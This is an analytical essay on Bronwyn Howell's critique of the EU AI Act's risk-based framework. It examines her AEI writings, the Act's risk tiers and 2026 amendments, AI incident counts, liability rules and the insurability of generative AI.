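# Bronwyn Howell's critique of the EU AI Act's risk framework

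## Howell, her AEI writings and the law she criticises

Bronwyn Howell, an academic at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, argues that the EU AI Act applies risk management to a technology whose harms nobody can list in advance. She holds that such rules can guard against harms people have already encountered but cannot prevent unforeseen ones.

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act is risk-based, so legal duties get stricter as the expected danger of a system, or of a use of it, rises. Howell objects to this basic approach. To rank dangers, a regulator needs some idea of what can go wrong and how likely it is, and she thinks much of this knowledge does not exist for the models behind products such as ChatGPT.

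She makes the case mainly through the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that solicits private donations. The introduction to *Regulating AI*, James Pethokoukis's podcast interview with her of 17 May 2024, lists her as a nonresident senior fellow at AEI, a faculty member of the business and government school at Victoria University of Wellington, and a senior research fellow at the University of Florida's Public Utility Research Center. She was still writing for AEI in December 2026. She researches the regulation and uptake of new technologies, including in health care. She also teaches decision-making under uncertainty, and she told Pethokoukis that the usual recommendation in that field is to wait for more information before regulating. Much of what she says about the Act applies that recommendation.

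AEI's writers on technology tend to favour markets over rules. Jamison (2025), in *AI needs an innovative free market to grow*, credits America's lead in AI models to free competition rather than to government ministries picking winners. AEI does not require its authors to agree, though. In September 2026 it ran *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, a commentary open to slowing frontier development if China shows matching restraint.

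### Her AEI pieces on AI regulation

Howell rarely criticises the Act alone. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post on AEI's blog AEIdeas, she treats the European and American regimes as applications of the precautionary principle, the rule that a possibly harmful innovation should be restricted until people understand or limit its harms. Her July post, *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), discusses the Act alongside the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August, *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* (2024) added a Californian bill, SB 1047, to these two. *AI Regulation Increases Certainty* (2024) is about early regulation in general and does not mention the Act. The longest of these works, the report *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World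 of Uncertainty* (2024), covers both Europe and the US.

For Howell, the EU and US approaches differ because the AI Act is binding, whereas American firms could choose among NIST's guidance and several sets of industry guidelines. She hoped that the better of these would prevail over time. In *Competition in AI Regulation* (2024), she worried that the Act would become the world's standard through the Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because firms adopt them worldwide or other legislatures copy them.

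The same series includes two autumn posts, *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* (2026) and *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (2026). The table's entries for both are based on AEI's summary lines.

| Date | Title | Format | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* | AEIdeas post | Regulators guard against the dangers of older technologies and may give the public a false sense of security. |
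| 17 May 2024 | *Regulating AI* | Podcast interview | Precaution presumes that people know which harms to look for, and with AI they often do not. |
| 27 June 2024 | *AI Regulation Increases Certainty—but for Whom?* | Post | Early rules fit new technology to an artificial environment and close off options. |
| 1 July 2024 | *Competition in AI Regulation: Essential for an Emerging Industry* | Post | A single global rulebook, set early, would be the worst outcome for a young industry. |
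| 23 July 2024 | *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* | AEIdeas post | Nobody can identify, assess or treat a risk that is still unknown. |
| 28 August 2024 | *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* | Post | Developers cannot answer for everything that others later do with their models. |
| 31 October 2024 | *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* | Report | Managing uncertainty differs from managing risk, and insurance may suit generative AI better. |
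| 25 September 2026 | *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?* | Post | AI leaders should look for solutions among themselves before passing the problem to politicians. |
| 4 December 2026 | *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* | Post | Managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. |

The 2024 posts are short and rely on analogies with early motor cars (April), tax law (June) and copyright (August). Howell also writes on subjects other than AI. AEI's *Technology and innovation* listing for April 2025 includes her writing on competition in satellite broadband, and many of her 2026 posts deal with age limits on social media. Two posts of August 2026 on AI in Australia and one of 13 November, *Ex Ante Digital Regulation* (2026), are closer to the Act. AEI summarises the November post as a warning that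 laws promoting contestability and fairness can bring short-term gains but harm innovation in the long term. "Ex ante" rules apply before a firm releases a product, while "ex post" rules, such as liability, apply after harm has occurred.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Parliament passed the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council of member governments approved it on 21 May, according to *The AI Act*, a GIS Reports essay hostile to the law. Howell's April post and the podcast therefore predate the final vote. Kaminski (2026), in a guide for American readers, traces the core of the Act to Europe's product safety regime and says it mainly targets predictive AI, which scores, sorts or forecasts. This is a difficulty for Howell, whose chief example is the large language model, because the Act deals with such models in a separate chapter.

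Article 5 bans the uses of AI at the top of the scale, known as prohibited practices. They include social scoring, harmful manipulation, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the inference of people's emotions at work or in school. Several of the bans have exceptions. Emotion inference, for instance, remains lawful for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

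High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties of any the Act allows. A system can be classed as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device or a lift, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers fields such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Classification depends mostly on use, so the same software can be high-risk in a recruitment office and free of special duties in a warehouse.

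Below that, Article 50 sets transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, is minimal-risk, and the Act adds almost nothing to the law that already applies to it.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, fall outside these risk tiers. Whatever others later build with the model, the company that supplies it must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The supplier of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model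 secure.

Howell is not always careful with these classes. In the podcast she connects a model's size with the high-risk class, although size matters only for the systemic-risk duties. In her July 2024 post she writes of "medium-risk applications", a class the Act does not contain; she apparently means high-risk systems. Neither slip invalidates her argument about unknown harms, but they make it harder to tell which of the Act's duties she means at a given point.

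### A CV-screening tool under the Act

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants. The tool uses a trained model to infer the ranking, so it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act does not prohibit ranking CVs, but if the firm added a feature that read applicants' emotions from a video interview, the ban on emotion inference at work would become relevant.

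Annex III lists systems intended for recruitment, expressly including those that analyse and filter job applications. A listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that merely converted CVs into a common format might be exempt. The ranking tool is high-risk because ranking applicants is a form of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, which the exemption never covers.

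The firm must now set up a risk management system and maintain it for as long as the tool is in use. Article 9 requires it to identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how they arise in normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. For a CV tool, the obvious risk is discrimination, such as a model that has learned from past hiring to mark women down. The firm must also take account of risks that show up in data gathered after the sale. Howell's objection applies to the duty to identify foreseeable risks, since that duty doesn't cover harms that nobody could reasonably foresee. The duty to consider data gathered after the sale allows some learning under the Act, but only after a problem has appeared.

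The other duties concern the quality of the training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the employer, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The wording is loose. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the Act asks for data with "appropriate statistical properties" without specifying them further, and leaves the provider to judge the level of risk. Loose wording can cover new techniques, but it also means a small firm has to guess what a regulator will accept.

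Silicon Continent's *The strange Kafka world of the EU* lists the AI Act's requirements for an imagined start-up with an AI teacher, ending with a certificate from a designated authority. The last step is lighter for a hiring tool, because the provider checks its own conformity, without an outside body, then affixes the CE mark and registers the tool in an EU database. The list also includes an authorised representative in the Union, but only providers based elsewhere need one. The other requirements are a real burden, and some fall on the employer, who must put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is in use.

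If the tool runs on a large language model from another company, that company owes the general-purpose duties and the software firm owes the high-risk ones. An employer who turns an ordinary chatbot into a CV-ranking system legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Howell complained in August 2024 that such regimes make developers answer for other people's uses. In the chatbot case, however, the Act moves most of the responsibility to the employer, though the original developer must still cooperate and supply information.

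### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, as the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* notes, but the duties did not start then. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. BISI's *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot* puts the delay for Annex III systems at up to 16 months and explains that the Commission tied the start to the availability of technical standards, which show firms how to comply. The new deadline was December 2027, and Euronews (2025) named CV analysis among the uses that would get the extra time. For AI inside regulated products, the Commission proposed a latest date of 2 August 2028, a year after the original one.

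Parliament and Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, finds many significant amendments in it but reports that the risk-based approach survived intact. Parliament adopted the package in June. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) holds that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, and it describes the changes as more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels had only gained time.

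Besides the delay, the European Commission proposed simpler technical documentation for somewhat larger companies, an end to the prescribed template for monitoring after sale, and lighter registration for systems that perform a harmless task in a high-risk field. These measures would cut paperwork, which Howell had called a "massive overhead" in the podcast, but would keep the assumption that a provider can identify the important risks beforehand.

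The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). Transparency duties started on 2 August 2026 and, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act*, also cover AI agents that deal with people or generate content. As of December 2026, the vendor of the CV tool has another year before Article 9 applies to it. The developers of the largest general-purpose models already have to assess and reduce systemic risks, so they will provide the first evidence on whether mandatory risk management can work for generative AI.

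## May and June 2024: precaution, false security and the cost of early rules

Three weeks before the podcast, Howell had used a story about early motor cars to explain her worry about AI rules in a post for AEI, and she and Pethokoukis returned to it in May. She writes that in the late nineteenth century, European and American rules required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of each car. He warned people that it was coming, and because the driver had to stay behind him, he also held the car to walking pace. Speed was a car's main advantage over a horse, so the public lost most of the invention's benefit.

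Howell attributes the rule to a common bias, the tendency to replace a problem we don't understand with one we already know how to solve. Lawmakers knew that runaway horses and carriages hurt people and that speed made runaways more likely, so they limited speed. But a trained driver had more control over an engine than a coachman had over an animal with a will of its own, so the rule addressed the danger of the old technology. Howell says it also gave pedestrians a false sense of security, because they learned to look out for the man instead of the car and had no practice with vehicles faster than horses once he had gone.

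She suspects AI regulators have made the same swap. In the podcast she gives bias, "political contamination" and deepfakes as harms lawmakers watch for because earlier technology produced them. If the real dangers of large models are different, the rules delay useful products without making anyone safer, and people who think the government has dealt with AI put off learning to live with it.

Her AI examples are weaker than the story. Hiring models can discriminate, and political deepfakes are now easy to make and hard to detect, as Reuel noted in *Responsible AI* (2024), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index. A familiar danger can still come from the new technology. To show that an AI rule is misdirected, Howell would need a case in which the old danger has largely gone, and the April post doesn't contain one.

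She also uses two versions of the precautionary principle. In the podcast she first describes a strict version, under which society releases an innovation only with a guarantee of no harm, or under tight conditions that keep harm below a set level. In the April post she describes a milder version, which lets an innovation go ahead with guard rails while people learn more. Apart from its bans, the Act is closer to the milder version, since a provider may sell a high-risk system once it has reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

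Howell's objection applies to both versions, because both need some idea of what the harm would be. With a new medicine, she says, the people who might suffer are obviously those who take it, and testing shows roughly which dose is safe. But the developer of an open-source language model doesn't control who builds on it or what for. A regulator who took every unknown harm seriously would never permit anything, so in her view regulators who apply precaution fall back on known harms.

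### What the flag law was for

The British history is more complicated than Howell's version. Parliament passed the flag rule in the Locomotives Act of 1865, when the machines on the road ran on steam. Snopes' *Walter Arnold, January 1896* quotes the act, which set a limit of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required a person at least 60 yards in front to warn "the riders and drivers of horses". So at least part of the worry was how horses would react to an engine, a real danger in streets full of animals.

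The first motor vehicle ran on British roads only in 1888, according to *The growth of motor traffic* in Traffic in Towns. *Locomotive Acts* on Kris Yotam's wiki dates the repeal of the flag requirement to 1878, although somebody still had to walk 20 yards ahead of the vehicle until Parliament exempted light vehicles in 1896. Traffic in Towns also gives the Acts a different purpose, to protect the railways from competition by steam coaches.

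This history partly supports Howell. The law fit cars badly, and if the railways were behind it, it is an early case of an established industry gaining from a safety rule. But it was an old statute whose wording happened to cover a machine its drafters had never seen, not a car regulation written too early. Because old law can fit a new technology as badly as new law can, the case complicates her preference for relying on existing law, such as liability, while AI develops.

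The claim about pedestrians is hard to check because Howell gives no accident figures. It also transfers poorly to some uses of AI. A pedestrian can see a car and learn to judge its speed, but a job applicant can't adapt to a ranking model she doesn't know about. She can't start learning until someone tells her about the model, as the Act requires. Still, the fear of false security extends beyond free-market think tanks. *The European Union's AI Act* also finds good reasons to doubt that the law will protect people effectively.

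The analogy mostly leaves out irreversible harm. The flag rule slowed travel for some years, and Parliament could repeal it. Howell ends the April post by remarking that we now think carbon emissions were the existential risk of the motor car. She offers this as a warning about foresight, and it is a fair one, because a list of known risks drawn up in 1890 would have missed carbon. But decades of driving didn't reveal the problem in time either. Waiting for more information works when mistakes are small and people can correct them, but it works badly when the damage comes first. The entries in Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* include a suicide that followed conversations with ChatGPT and a stroke during surgery with an AI-enabled navigation system. AI's role in both is alleged, but if the allegations are true, liability law can only compensate the families or the patient.

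### Politicians, paperwork and deep pockets

Howell told Pethokoukis that the flurry of AI regulation is a "safety valve for the politicians". In her account, the public demands action and officials who wait look negligent, so governments act before they have identified the problem. This is plausible, but she offers no evidence about particular lawmakers, and the timing fits only partly, since the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT. Haste is more likely in the provisions that Kaminski's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) describes as later additions to a product-safety core. Michael Kolain, a digital-rights advocate who defends the law, concedes that its drafters wrote much of it under time pressure.

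She also said in the podcast that parliament had not yet signed the Act, although it had approved the text two months earlier.

Kolain's remark comes from *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), the best evidence so far on Howell's complaint about paperwork. The study, by Hacker, Kilian and Costas, drew on 15 interviews with companies and civil society groups in September and October 2025, and on a workshop. The sample is small, the German AI Association supported the study, and the high-risk duties did not yet apply, so firms were mostly describing what they expected. Even so, they consistently named documentation as one of the heaviest burdens. A manager at Jungheinrich, a forklift maker, disliked having to produce 20 or 50 documents and then keep every one up to date.

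Howell argues that such work contributes nothing productive and pulls research towards the regulator's agenda. Many of the companies made a narrower complaint, that they had to do the same work twice. The online bank N26 put the overlap between the Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90 per cent, and SAP expected to report a single incident under several EU laws. Empion, which works in hiring, regards documentation as part of good engineering and said the requirements were "by no means unfeasible". If duplication is the main waste, lawmakers can remove much of it by merging procedures without dropping the requirements.

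The evidence better supports Howell's view that large firms have an advantage. She argued that high compliance costs will leave only well-funded companies able to take part. Small firms told Hacker and colleagues the same, and one said that a start-up needs a regulatory officer from its first day. Customers also tend to favour big suppliers because they assume those suppliers will be compliant. Experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, also supports her view. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026) cites a study across 61 countries in which firms with heavy exposure to EU markets lost on average 8 per cent of profits and 2 per cent of sales. Small technology companies suffered more, while big IT providers saw no significant decline.

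Howell also wondered whether the EU wants wealthy companies in the market as a "de facto insurance fund" for damage. Here she relied on her mistaken link between a model's size and the high-risk class. Size matters only for general-purpose models. Even City Journal's hostile *Europe Blunders on AI* describes the high-risk class through uses such as credit scoring and résumé filtering. A five-person company's CV-ranking tool is high-risk however small its model. This undercuts the insurance theory for high-risk systems but strengthens her point about small firms.

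She also worries about open-source software. She thinks much of the best innovation comes from students and hobbyists who like risk and work with free models, and that rules written for the most fearful members of society will shut them out. The Act exempts many open-source models from some duties. But Hacker and colleagues found that a company building a high-risk product on an open model often can't learn how the developer trained it, and so struggles to show compliance.

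FII Institute (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the largest open-source provider withheld EU releases in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk, and that nearly 60 per cent of EU and UK developers in a survey had delayed launches. Because the UK is outside the EU, the survey figure can't measure the effect of the Act alone.

### Developers' incentives and the 123 incidents

Howell thinks developers have good reason to be careful even without the Act, since releasing something harmful is against their interest. She points to the tests, benchmarks and industry conventions that existed before any AI law took effect, and to the liability law that applies after an accident.

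Companies do have this incentive, but it covers only harm that also hurts the company. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts shortly after its developer, xAI, relaxed its safety filters in an update. After a public outcry, xAI removed the posts and suspended the bot's text replies. Public pressure worked quickly, though after the fact, because everybody could see the output. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), which recounts the episode, also finds that nearly all leading developers publish their scores on capability tests, but few publish scores on safety and fairness tests. The companies do run internal checks, but outsiders can't compare them.

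Howell supported her view with a Stanford figure of 123 AI incidents in 2023, which she called an "infinitesimally small proportion" of the daily use of ChatGPT and its rivals. But Reuel took that figure from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of documented cases that also covers self-driving cars and facial recognition. Dividing it by chatbot use therefore doesn't give a meaningful incident rate.

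The larger problem is that the database counts reports. A case gets in only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, and an editor then accepts it. A candidate whom a biased model rejects will probably never know why. Coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. One entry can also cover many victims. Atherton lists a single incident in which Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake.

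Totals for past years also keep changing. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4 per cent, which puts 2023 at about 149 (233 divided by 1.564), not 123.

The latest full-year count is 362, for 2025. According to Atherton, the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, which took its numbering to 1618. This growth is limited evidence against Howell because it partly reflects where the editors looked. Atherton says one cluster of entries exists because he went back through local reporting in Kosovo.

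Other methods produce quite different totals. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, found 435 incidents in January 2026 through an automated search of news in many languages. By September, its listings had reached about 17,629, including hazards that had not yet caused harm. Companies also know of events that outsiders never hear about. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents with AI agents at OpenAI and other developers, most with no known real-world harm.

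We can't tell from any of these figures whether AI does little harm or a lot. For a better record, companies would need to report what they see, and the Act requires this for serious incidents. Howell treats the Act's reporting as overhead, but some of it would provide the evidence her argument lacks.

### Who gains certainty from regulation

Howell (2024), in *AI Regulation Increases Certainty—but for Whom?*, starts from the calls for regulation that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and others made in 2023. She writes that a cynic would say companies with a head start want to make it expensive for rivals to follow, while a realist would say they want relief from uncertainty. She compares regulation to tax, which nobody enjoys paying but which a firm can plan for if it knows the rules. She spends most of the post on the realist's explanation.

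Altman's behaviour suggests that he cared about the content of the rules at least as much as about having rules at all. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* reports that nine days after he testified to the US Senate, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. A company may want rules that keep out competitors or make the market predictable and still object to the particular rules proposed, so the episode doesn't settle which of Howell's two motives was stronger.

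She doubts that governments can supply the certainty anyway. She writes that the state is "as blind" as the developers about what will happen. It can create a safe space for new products, but officials design that space from what they already know, and products that work inside it may fail outside. Her evidence is one sentence about the heavily regulated European technology market of the past 30 years. Vinals Musquera and Brennen warn against this sort of comparison, because fragmented legal systems and smaller venture capital markets also hold European start-ups back.

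The blindness argument weakens Howell's own case for self-restraint as well as the case for regulation. In the podcast she says that engineers may be poor judges of how society will use their systems because they specialise so narrowly. If so, their wish to avoid harm gives little protection against harms they don't foresee.

Howell's realist has better support. Vinals Musquera and Brennen find mixed evidence on whether regulation as such reduces innovation, but much more consistent evidence that unclear rules do. It makes sense for a firm to wait when it can't get its money back and doesn't know what the law will require. In American medical technology, the first device of a new kind spends about a third longer in the approval process than later ones, and the delay shrinks when regulators publish objective guidance.

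This is an argument against early rules if they are vague, and the Act's rules often are. The FII Institute piece cites a study in which 40 per cent of EU AI start-ups could not tell which risk class they belonged to. But firms would not necessarily prefer to have no Act. SAP told Hacker and colleagues that it would rather comply with one European law than with 27 national ones. Companies generally supported the risk-based approach but struggled to apply it.

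Delay can also do harm once a law has been passed. The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union’s AI Regulation* (2026) criticises the Digital Omnibus for making substantial changes shortly before duties were due to apply. Companies that had prepared early were among those hurt by this unsettled period. Empion's head of research, who had started early, complained in autumn 2025 that firms trying to comply were spending heavily while others ignored the law because there was still no authority to enforce it.

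## July to October 2024: why managing risk is not managing uncertainty

In her July post for AEI, Howell writes that to manage a harm, a company needs a theory of what the harm is and how it arises, a way to detect it, and an instrument that prevents it or limits its effects. The instrument must be effective and reliable, with few missed cases and few false alarms, and it must cost less than the harm it is meant to avert.

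A CV-ranking tool can meet most of these conditions. The vendor can define the harm as women ranking below equally qualified men, test for it by swapping the names on identical CVs, and retrain the model if the ranking changes. Even a known danger can be hard to control reliably. Suppose one chatbot request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests but also blocks 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it will stop 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and block 9,999 harmless ones. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on what the dangerous requests could lead to.

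Howell thinks large language models fail the first condition. Developers release them for other people to use and modify in countless ways, and don't know why a model produces a particular output, so nobody can list all the harms beforehand. Companies will therefore manage the harms they have already met, such as bias or errors in specific tasks. She adds that people cannot treat an unknown risk or even detect it after the event. The claim about detection goes too far, because people often discover a harm by suffering it. The alternative she proposed in October, compensating people after they are harmed, depends on such discoveries.

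According to Howell, both the Act and the NIST framework follow the steps of ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management: identify risks, analyse and rank them, treat them, monitor the results and consult the people involved. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good surprises, but she says that in practice companies look almost entirely at bad ones. She also objects that these processes measure success by the developer's objectives instead of society's. This is only partly true of the Act, because Article 9 covers risks to other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, though it largely leaves the developer to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

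### Expected loss, uncertainty and ignorance

Suppose a firm faces a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million. Its expected loss is $10,000, so a safeguard that removes the danger for $5,000 is worth buying. Now suppose the firm knows only that the chance is between 0.01 and 10 per cent. The expected loss could be from $100 to $100,000. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance is above 0.5 per cent, but the firm can't tell whether it is. And if nobody has thought of this kind of loss, the firm won't do the calculation.

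Howell's July post describes probability times magnitude as risk "in the Knightian sense", but that product is the expected loss. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. Howell (2024) had stated this distinction correctly in April, in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) draws finer distinctions in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*. He uses "Knightian uncertainty" for situations in which people can name the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. If they know a range, he calls the uncertainty bounded, and if they can't even name the outcomes, he calls it ignorance. Howell's argument about unlisted harms is mostly about ignorance. The difference matters because a regulator who knows a range can still do a break-even calculation, while one who can't name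 the harm cannot. For example, Sunstein says that if a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it without waiting for better probabilities.

In her April post, Howell counted 767 uses of "risk" in the Act and found "uncertainty" only in the sense of legal uncertainty. The word count is weak evidence, because the duty to act on data gathered after sale deals with unforeseen harm without using the word "uncertainty". Article 3 gives her better support. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but providers don't have to quantify either. A provider can therefore rate a harm's probability as "low" when it has no way of knowing it, and the guess will look like an assessment.

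The October report extends the argument to the history of software. Howell accepts that risk management probably works for older, symbolic AI, in which programmers write the rules. She thinks it fits generative models badly because they are meant to produce endless variety and because they operate among people whose reactions are also hard to predict.

Many systems on the Act's high-risk list belong to neither group. A CV-ranking model learns its rules from data, but it does one job in one setting, and its makers can name most of the ways it is likely to go wrong. Howell's argument is therefore weaker against Article 9, which mostly covers such products, than against the separate duty to assess systemic risk in general-purpose models. Martin Ebers, a legal scholar who supports risk-based regulation, shares her doubts about that duty. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*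 (2024), he says it is difficult or even impossible to set precise standards for the systemic risks of a model that people can use in any industry. He attributes the threshold of 10^25 operations mainly to lobbying by France and Germany for their own start-ups.

### Banned and listed uses

Howell also objects to how the Act decides what to forbid. She says lawmakers picked situations they considered too important for AI, without weighing what society would gain and lose from an application. Her example is the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. In the May podcast with Pethokoukis, she had made a similar criticism of the annex of high-risk uses, which she thinks is based more on which parts of society lawmakers want to protect than on how dangerous the software is. She suggested that if the aim is to protect certain people, perhaps the law should limit who may use AI rather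 than who may produce it.

Her quotation of the ban on emotion recognition stops just before the exception for medical and safety reasons, which is in the same sentence of Article 5. Recital 44 justifies the ban on the grounds that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, that the systems are unreliable, and that employees and pupils are in a weak position relative to those who would use them. This amounts to a rough judgement that the harm is serious and the benefit doubtful. But Howell is right that it is not a cost-benefit analysis and that, outside the exception, a company cannot escape the ban by proving that its system works and that employees gain from it.

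Whether it is a defect depends on what the ban is for. If the ban protects a fundamental right, the usual view is that conduct either violates the right or doesn't. Ebers criticises the Act for treating rights as quantities of risk, because anyone analysing risk across society can dismiss even an immense harm to one person. On this view, a flat ban suits a right better than the trade-off Howell asks for.

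Ebers agrees with her, however, that lawmakers never properly justified their lists. The European Commission admitted that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and it relied heavily on a public consultation that used closed questions and suggested answers. Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation. He calls the result largely arbitrary and a political compromise.

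The high-risk list is more flexible than Howell suggests. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, though the burden is on the provider. Ebers notes that even the maker of a harmless tool for finding duplicates in a dataset may have to document why it should be exempt. Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove uses. When it adds or changes one, the many criteria it considers include the size and likelihood of the benefits to individuals and society. The Act therefore gives some weight to benefits, but only in later changes to the list. The Commission can't use this power on the bans in Article 5, which only new legislation can alter.

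### The claim about strict liability

Howell wrote in July that EU developers "could be held strictly liable" for harm if they had breached a regulatory obligation. The Act contains no such rule. It provides for fines but doesn't itself give an injured person a claim for damages. "Strictly liable" is also an odd term here, because strict liability normally means liability without proof of fault, and breaching a legal duty is a common way of being at fault.

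The proposed AI Liability Directive would have connected the Act to compensation, but claimants would still have had to show fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that a breach of the Act caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, is closer to what Howell describes. It applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and a court must presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job offer. Unless national law excludes this defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody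 could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Liability after the event can therefore leave the same gap for unforeseeable harms that Howell finds in rules made beforehand.

### Use-specific rules

In the October report, Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns about generative AI. She recommends rules for specific uses instead of generic ones, along with ways to redress harm, and thinks insurance is a more constructive way forward than risk management. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes the report's further proposals that regulators teach people to manage their own exposure to AI and consider one or more insurance funds, perhaps international, to compensate people it harms. She also sees some benefit in letting independent third parties evaluate models and training data.

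In a passage that HealthExec quotes, Howell writes that firms following US guidelines will give greater assurance and reduce more harm than firms following the EU rules, though at a higher cost. This doesn't fit well with the rest of her argument, because by her own account the US guidelines are also standard risk management. If one version reduces more harm than another, risk management does help with generative AI, even though it will miss some harms.

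Annex III is already a list of uses, but the Act imposes much the same duties on a CV-ranking tool, an exam-marking system and software for border control. A use-specific regime could set a separate test for each. One possible model is European law on medical devices, which allows a manufacturer to justify a risk by the benefit to patients. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same argument for a diagnostic system that is accurate but opaque.

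A regulator who knows banking or medicine will probably write better rules for that sector than a general AI office would. But a banking regulator who writes rules in advance still has to foresee what can go wrong, even if the area is smaller. Sector-by-sector regulation would be fundamentally different from the Act's approach if each sector waited for harm before regulating, but it would then depend heavily on redress.

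### How insurers price what they cannot measure

In the earlier example, the chance of losing $1 million may be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 per cent, so an insurer would have to charge close to $100,000 to be safe. A careful firm whose real expected loss is $100 won't pay that, but the most dangerous firms will, which leaves the insurer with the worst customers. Economists call this adverse selection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that insurers are in roughly this position. They can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its claimed safety controls exist.

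Many customers also depend on the same few models, so they could all suffer losses at once, which is a problem for an insurer even if it knows the probability exactly. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer can expect claims of about $10 million, and the total will rarely exceed $20 million. If one faulty model would cause all the losses together, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

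The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions of insurability. By CSIS's count, AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and the insurer's access to information, and met only one comfortably. CSIS also stresses how widely the losses vary, from 812 Canadian dollars for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of insuring AI, because an insurer would price bad customer advice and copyright claims separately.

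Insurers have mostly responded by limiting what they cover. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and US state commissioners had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April, according to reporting that CSIS cites. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Still, an analysis of 14 kinds of AI risk across eight types of business insurance found cover available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. Yet more than 90 per cent of the 600 corporate insurance buyers in a Geneva Association survey said they needed cover for AI threats.

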